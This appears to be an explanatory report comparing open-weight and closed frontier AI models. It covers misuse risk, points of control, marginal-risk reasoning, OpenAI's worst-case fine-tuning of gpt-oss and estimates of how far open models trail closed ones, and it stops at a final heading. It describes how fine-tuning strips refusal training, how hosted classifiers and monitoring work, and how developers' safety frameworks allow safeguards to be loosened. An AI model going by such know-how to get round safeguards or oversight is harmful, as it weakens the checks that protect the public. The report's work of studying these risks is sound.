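# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: misuse risk, points of control and concentration of capability

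## What is released, who can run it and who keeps control

A finished AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its chosen partners, and everyone else uses the model over the internet. Most frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability available at a given date, are closed.

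Governments, companies and researchers disagree about when developers should publish weights. Three questions lie behind the disagreement:

- How much misuse does each kind of model enable, for example in cyberattacks or in work on biological weapons?
- Where in the supply chain can a government or a company still see, refuse, limit or stop an activity? Such a place is a point of control.
- Does capability end up with a few developers and chip suppliers? The term for this is concentration.

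A model's size, which is separate from its openness, affects what is released, who can run it and who keeps control. Some open-weight models run on a phone, while others need an entire data-centre server.

### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and people can copy the file that contains them like any other. The file's size depends mainly on the number of weights, which developers state as the parameter count. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu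 Dhabi, lists file sizes of 2.2 gigabytes for a model with 0.9 billion parameters and 758 gigabytes for one with 375 billion.

To run a model, someone loads the weights into a computer's memory, usually the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. A program then reads the prompt, computes one token, adds it to the text and repeats. This requires the weights, enough memory and some free software, but not the training data or any contact with the developer. Running a model also costs far less than training it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. When a developer publishes the weights, people who could never have paid to develop such a model can run it.

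Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A law firm might collect several thousand good contracts, run training software on them and save the altered weights as a new model. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages and medical notes as other uses. The same procedure works with harmful examples, and it can undo a developer's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests. More extensive further training can also raise a model's general performance. *JFinBench* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI and is the same size, scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on Japanese financial certification exams.

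### Hosted access

Hosted access means using a model on someone else's servers, through a website or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. The user sends a prompt to the host, which runs the model and returns the output, so the user never holds the weights.

Because every request passes through the host's machines, the host can put safeguards around the model as well as inside it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check requests. If a classifier flagged a request as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's outputs, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread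 over many requests.

Some hosts also offer fine-tuning. The customer supplies the examples, the host trains the model, and the new weights stay on the host's servers. Open-weight models can be hosted too. For example, Moonshot AI sells API access to Kimi K3, which anyone may download.

### The range of release

There are several levels of access between a secret model and a fully published one. The most restrictive is internal use. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results that, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came from an "internal frontier model". Outsiders could check the proofs but could not use the model.

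Under partner access, a developer offers a model only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security work or biomedical research must apply and pass verification. A developer can therefore offer the same weights to both the public and partners, with different safeguards for each. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

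Within general hosted access, Bengio and colleagues distinguish models that people can reach only through one application, models with an API, and models that customers can fine-tune through the API. Each step lets outsiders do more with the model without giving them the weights.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary in the range of release options at the publication of weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can update its filters, monitor usage, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Once it publishes them, it can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold.

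Full publication includes more than the final weights. For the K2-Horizon models, the university also released 380 intermediate versions from training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. Other researchers can use this material to study how the models developed and, with enough computing power, to repeat the training.

### Why "open-weight" is the more exact term

People often call all downloadable models "open source". The phrase comes from software, where it means anyone can read the source code and use, change and share it with few conditions. Most downloadable models fail to meet that definition in one of two ways.

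Anyone with a model's weights can run and alter it, but the weights do not reveal which texts it was trained on or how the developer trained it. For example, Google released the weights of Gemma 4 12B, a small model, under a permissive software licence, but did not offer the training data in its announcement.

The other is the licence, and Moonshot AI wrote its own for Kimi K3. The technology news site TechInformed reports that certain businesses that sell access to the model must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that products above set thresholds of users or revenue must carry its branding. Specialists still mix the terms "open-source" and "open-weight". LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) calls Kimi K3 an open-source model, while Moonshot calls it open-weight. Bengio and colleagues note that experts still dispute which components a developer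 must publish for a model to count as "open source". "Open-weight" avoids the dispute because it means only that the weights are available, which is the fact that control depends on.

### Who sees what along the supply chain

A model reaches its user through a chain of companies, and each can see a different part of how it is used. The table lists the usual limits on what each company can see.

| Layer | What happens there | What that party can observe |
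|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Firms such as Nvidia design AI chips, and factories such as TSMC's make them | Who orders how many chips of which type; normally nothing about their later use |
| Data centres and cloud | Operators house the chips and rent them out | Which customer uses how many chips and for how long; not ordinarily the content of the work |
| Developer | Trains the model and decides on release | Its own training and tests, and requests to its own servers; nothing from copies that others run |
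| Model hub or host | A hub such as Hugging Face stores weights for download; a host runs the model for customers | A hub sees uploads and downloads; a host can see prompts and outputs |
| Application builder | Builds a product on top of a model | Its own customers and what they do inside the product |
| User | Sends requests, or runs the model directly | The prompts, the outputs and what becomes of them |

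One company may operate at several layers. Google designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing, trains closed models and publishes the Gemma family. Contracts can also change where a company's control ends. For example, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers requests that arrive through other companies' platforms.

Every request to a closed model passes through someone other than the user, but a person who downloads open weights and runs them at home can be host, application builder and user at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that releases weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. This admission carries some weight because several of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes frontier models itself. They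 add that closed developers also have a limited view, since an API provider sees the requests an application sends but often knows little about what the application is for.

### Why nobody can take back published weights

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall or alter those copies.

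A hub can delete a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misusers, who may not find the model elsewhere, but a determined person can get it from anyone who kept or reposted a copy. A host that finds a flaw can fix the model for all its customers at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. The publisher also has little time to reconsider after release. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, LMSYS had software ready for running the model and training it further.

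A closed developer keeps more control over its model than a publisher of open weights does, but that control depends on security. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could run it without the host's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

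The permanence of an open-weight release also benefits honest users. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models during the suspension and could do nothing about it. A hospital or university that runs its own copy of an open-weight model does not depend on the developer to keep providing it.

### Size is a separate question from openness

Small and large models exist on both sides of the divide:

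| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Gemma 4 12B (Google): about 12 billion parameters; runs on a laptop | Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic): parameter count undisclosed; hosted access only |
| **Large** | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI): 2.8 trillion parameters; needs data-centre hardware | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic): parameter count undisclosed; hosted access only |

The closed column is based on Anthropic's positioning and pricing of its models, because the company does not publish their sizes. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists the parameter counts of both Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 as "Unknown". For someone who uses a closed model, size affects little besides price and speed. Whatever its size, the model runs on the host's machines, and the host can see the requests.

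The size of an open-weight model determines who can run it without help. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* lists the model's memory requirement as 16 gigabytes, which many ordinary laptops have. After downloading the model, the laptop's owner can run it offline, and then no other party in the supply chain sees how they use it.

Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, states that the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters to compute any one token. This reduces computation, but the rest must still be readily available because the next token may need different ones. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits into a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre GPUs. It needs at least sixteen GPUs if they are B200s, a less capable chip of the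 same generation. These are the minimums for running the model at all. For deployment, Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

Few individuals own such machines. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 must either rent hardware from a cloud company, which knows who its customer is, or send their requests to a host, which can read them. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of malicious modification of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models both take substantial computing power and expertise. This inference holds for a given model on given hardware, but cheaper ways of running models can weaken it.

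A model's size is an imperfect guide to its capability. Across nine open-weight models, *JFinBench* found a strong correlation between parameter count and exam score (0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation), but one of the nine, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat three models with about twice its parameters.

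## Marginal risk: how much harm a release adds

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the harm the release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Someone planning a fraud, for example, can already write emails by hand, search the web, use a hosted model or download an older open-weight one.

### What the term means

Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the baseline, which is the risk without it. Total risk, or absolute risk, is the risk from every source. If a certain kind of attacker has a 5% chance of success without a new model and a 7% chance with it, the total risk is 7% and the marginal risk is two percentage points.

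"Marginal" here means additional, and a marginal risk can be large. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 60% would have a marginal risk of 55 percentage points. A model that raised it from 60% to 61% would add only one point, although the total risk would be very large.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Harm also depends on the number of attempts and the damage each success does, as well as the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a release raises the number of attempts from 100 to 300 and the success rate stays at 5%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from five to fifteen.

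Developers like the concept of marginal risk partly because comparing two models on the same test is much simpler than measuring total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, points out that catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability.

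### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models. Several of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or distribute such models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted their six steps from computer security:

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
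2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already stands in the way, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Marginal risk.** Show what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. **Ease of defence.** Estimate how readily people could adapt their defences to the addition.
6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions and what would change the result.

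The steps on defences are easy to overlook. A model may write a convincing phishing email, but the email must still get past filters that work the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse: spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed all six steps. The studies of spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no adequate evidence at the fourth step. The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not examine the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger. The biology study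 did not compare a model's information about dangerous pathogens with what anyone could find on the internet. These gaps leave the marginal risk unknown but, as Kapoor and colleagues say, do not prove the studies wrong.

They also assessed two specific cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long had tools for this and defenders have better access to their own systems. The operator of a hosted service would also struggle to tell a criminal from a security researcher, so closing the model would help less than it might seem. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexualised images of real people. Users could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models, and there were documented victims. Model size weighed heavily in this judgment, because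 many of these models could run on a phone or a laptop, which made it infeasible to stop their spread.

The first verdict is now dated. It depended on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. In 2026, Zhang cited early polling of experts that suggests the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term, and noted that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns. The framework can account for such changes, but only if someone repeats the assessment.

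### The argument for release, premise by premise

People who favour publishing a particular model often argue as follows:

1. Those who would misuse the capability can already get it.
2. Publishing the model therefore adds little risk.
3. The benefits of publishing exceed the added risk.
4. The developer should therefore publish.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a version of this case, arguing that even the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that others, such as banks and suppliers of synthetic DNA, can still block harm.

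**Is the capability already available?** A capability is already available only if the same people can get it in a form they can use. If a closed model has the capability but its safeguards stop a would-be attacker, that attacker does not have it. Kapoor and colleagues caution that safeguards on hosted models also fail, so nobody should assume that a closed release is safe. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it after fine-tuning, not by how it behaves on release. Williams and colleagues warn that companies' public statements about their models can be incomplete or exaggerated. A developer that compares its unmodified model with a rival's advertised scores could therefore misjudge both models.

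**Does it follow that the release adds little?** Only under further conditions. Williams and colleagues examine a closely related decision, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a similar model with weaker ones is already out. They identify three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same:

- Bad actors know about the other model. In practice they may know only the famous one.
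- They can switch to it easily. Moving from a hosted service to a model they must run themselves can be hard.
- Using both models together gives no extra advantage. Williams and colleagues think this one is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

The same conditions apply to publishing weights. Model size also matters, and a comparison of test scores would miss its effect. If a new model matches an older one but runs on a laptop instead of a server, many more people can use the same capability.

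Open-weight models have substantial benefits for research, privacy and adaptation. AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. But the benefits of a new release, like its risks, need to be measured against what is already available. If a hospital can already run a comparable open-weight model, another one gives it only a slightly better option. An advocate who counts all the benefits of openness but only the additional risk of the release is using two different baselines.

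Even with matching baselines, someone must weigh many modest benefits against a small chance of disaster. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework has no mechanism for doing this.

When the evidence is thin, the conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof. AI Frontiers argues that general-purpose technology should be allowed by default and that restrictions need confident evidence of harm. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Both points can be true. The strongest reason to put more of the burden on the developer is that it can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. Waiting also has a drawback, because users meanwhile depend on a few companies.

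### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested these premises on gpt-oss before publishing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when users can change the model.

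The team worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models. It produced altered versions that did not refuse requests, and trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions. The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

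OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had rated o3 below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 mainly tests whether gpt-oss is unacceptably capable, while the comparison with the open-weight models tests what it would add to the capabilities they already provide.

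#### Biology

The main biology tests measured knowledge and problem-solving that could matter for making a biological weapon. The paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also give scores for human experts:

| Test | Expert scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Altered gpt-oss scored above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile of experts); 80% (experts' most common answers) | All models scored above 63%, none above 80% |
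| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median); 54% (higher expert benchmark) | All models scored below both |
| Errors in unpublished protocols from experts' own laboratory work | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models scored below |

The models were therefore strong on written knowledge and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. The altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the multiple-choice test and below it on the other tests. In the model card, which covers the final release rather than a near-final version, o3 scores highest on the multiple-choice test as well.

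The altered gpt-oss was generally more capable than the three other open-weight models, but mostly by a small margin. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on published protocols, and within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. It was clearly ahead on unpublished protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The altered model's average score on these was about the same as o3's and three to five points above that of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

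#### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The main test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the unaltered model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

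OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking results only with o3's. The results show that gpt-oss was below a level that worried the company, but not whether it was better at hacking than existing open-weight models.

#### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe the net new harm as "limited".

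The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated the baseline and overstated what gpt-oss added. It also used small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method as outsiders and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

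Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach for relying on "a moving target" and internal frameworks, with no external oversight. The outside review partly answers the criticism about oversight, although OpenAI still made the decision. The "moving target" criticism is well founded. According to the model card, OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger than that model. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited their progress as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, so the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss fell because other companies had released their models first.

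Open-weight models have improved greatly since gpt-oss. Zhang lists two stronger ones: DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale of December 2025, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026, which had the best results of its time in searching and browsing the web. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. The gpt-oss results do not show how dangerous an attacker could make these newer models. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach "High".

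### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. In an invented series of ten releases, an attacker has a 5% chance of success without AI, and developers may publish any model that adds no more than three percentage points to what is already available. Each model adds two points, so all ten may be published. The first raises the attacker's chance to 7%, the second to 9% and the tenth to 25%, although developers could not have published a single model that added all twenty points at once.

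A developer can therefore pass a marginal-risk test by taking smaller steps, as the LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out. Risk also grows with the number of developers. In the post's example, ten companies that each add 1% risk in a month together add 10%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this gradual increase to a frog in slowly heating water, and Wallace and colleagues warn of the same danger.

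Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so it remains part of every later comparison and the baseline can hardly fall. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparison with the previous open-weight release as a basis for publishing a new one, and calls the practice a "slippery slope".

The objection applies only if the additions are real, and tests cannot reliably separate a small addition from none. On some of OpenAI's tests the margin of error was several percentage points wide, so a developer could honestly report no measurable increase for ten releases in a row while capability kept rising.

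The shifting baseline can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first find that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's test is met only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so neither of two models equally able to assist would meet it.

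Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

### Fixed baselines, absolute limits and cumulative budgets

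There are three main ways to stop the accumulation, and each would end the invented series at a definite point.

**A fixed baseline** compares every model with the same starting point, such as the technology of 2023. If a model may add at most ten points to the original 5%, the fifth release passes and the sixth fails. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to set such a baseline by estimating the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then how to calculate what the models add. But if a rival has ignored the baseline and already published the seventh model, refusing to publish the sixth prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed standards could hold back a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, while a moving baseline allows "risk creep".

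**An absolute limit** sets a maximum for total risk, whatever its source. With a limit of 20%, the seventh release passes at 19% and the eighth fails at 21%. Tse and colleagues propose something similar, with green, yellow and red zones. Under their proposal, a developer would suspend release if its model crossed a red line, however little risk it added beyond that of other models. The threshold would depend on how well society can absorb the harm, so better defences could allow the release of more capable models. Total risk is difficult to measure, however, and developers turned to marginal risk to avoid estimating it.

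**A cumulative budget** caps the sum of all additions. A budget of ten points would run out after the fifth release, like the fixed baseline, but a regulator could divide it among developers or spread it over several years. Without an agreed division, the first developers to publish would use it up. Tse and colleagues recommend a weaker version, in which developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

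These remedies can work together. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* keeps marginal risk as a way to make restrictions proportionate, but says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. That seems the best use of the concept, because a marginal comparison can show whether withholding one model would help but not whether the total risk is acceptable.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

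Developers do not agree on a baseline, and some do not state one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed their safety policies, found them inconsistent and recommended that each developer say which kind it uses. The tenth model in the invented series, which gives the attacker a 25% chance, shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose also that a hosted model with working safeguards would give the same attacker a 10% chance:

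| Baseline | Attacker's chance at the baseline | Added by the tenth model | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 20 points | How much risk society should accept from AI |
| Existing open-weight models | 23% | 2 points | Whether one developer should publish one more model |
| Closed models with safeguards | 10% | 15 points | Whether models this capable should be open-weight at all |

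All three figures are correct. The two-point figure measures the effect of one developer's decision, because a developer acting alone cannot remove the nine earlier models. It is misleading for a government writing a rule for all future releases, because the government can influence the whole series.

The gpt-oss study answers the middle question best, but it did not measure how much the model would help a novice compared with having no AI. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that AI models were not significantly more helpful than internet access for obtaining information for a biological attack, but those studies tested older models.

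The comparison with o3 does not quite answer the third question. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent an attacker who had got around the safeguards. gpt-oss would have added more compared with the o3 that ordinary customers used, and how much more depends on how often the safeguards worked. In the hacking tests, the difference would have been slight because the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

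## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Many capabilities appear first in closed models, behind their developers' safeguards, and later in models that anyone can download. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for the leading open-weight models of 2026 range from about two months to about eight.

### Calculating a lag

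Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On a set of short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released on 5 February. Measured by release dates, the lag on those tasks was 131 days, or a little over four months.

The calculation uses the closed model that had reached the same level. Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger closed models by June, and the lag does not measure how much stronger they were.

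The lag also grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with the Progress Index, a combined score that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. On 4 November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, then 64 days old. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

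### The UK study of hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. It published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in July 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in April. Each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

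The institute first gave the models 70 "narrow" tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website or breaking cryptography. It sorts these tasks by the experience a person would typically need:

- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 suit someone with one to three years in security.
- 19 suit someone with three to ten years.
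- 8 suit an expert with more than ten years.

Each model attempted every task five times, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and was scored on its average success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, five months older.

The institute then tested whether the models could carry out a complete attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the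 frontier of hacking ability.

UK AISI estimated from these results that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

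| | Closed model | Open-weight model it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the network | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

The task prices cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The institute used other companies to host the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

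The institute probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to them. It used fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. A model that stalls on a network may lack hacking skill, or it may be unable to follow a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The results do not extend to other fields, such as biology.

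The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The institute did not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

### The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro more broadly and found it about eight months behind. The nine benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

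To combine the results, CAISI used a method from exam scoring called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then scaled the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had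 released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the models scored 44% and 78%, respectively. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%.

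CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. The eight-month figure is still open to criticism:

- One ability score per model hides an uneven profile. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind it in hacking.
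- Equal weighting of the fields is a judgement. Only one of the nine benchmarks tested abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as three mathematics contests together.
- Outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI had not yet described PortBench in detail.
- CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

Other evidence also points to longer lags on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. This may be partly because developers tune their models to well-known tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects this of Kimi K3, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also contribute to the difference. The House Homeland Security Committee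 (2026) attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese models to capabilities taken from American ones.

CAISI's price comparison was less favourable to DeepSeek than the UK one. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. Much of the saving in the UK study therefore came from comparing DeepSeek with an expensive closed model.

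CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which agrees with the UK result on narrow tasks.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

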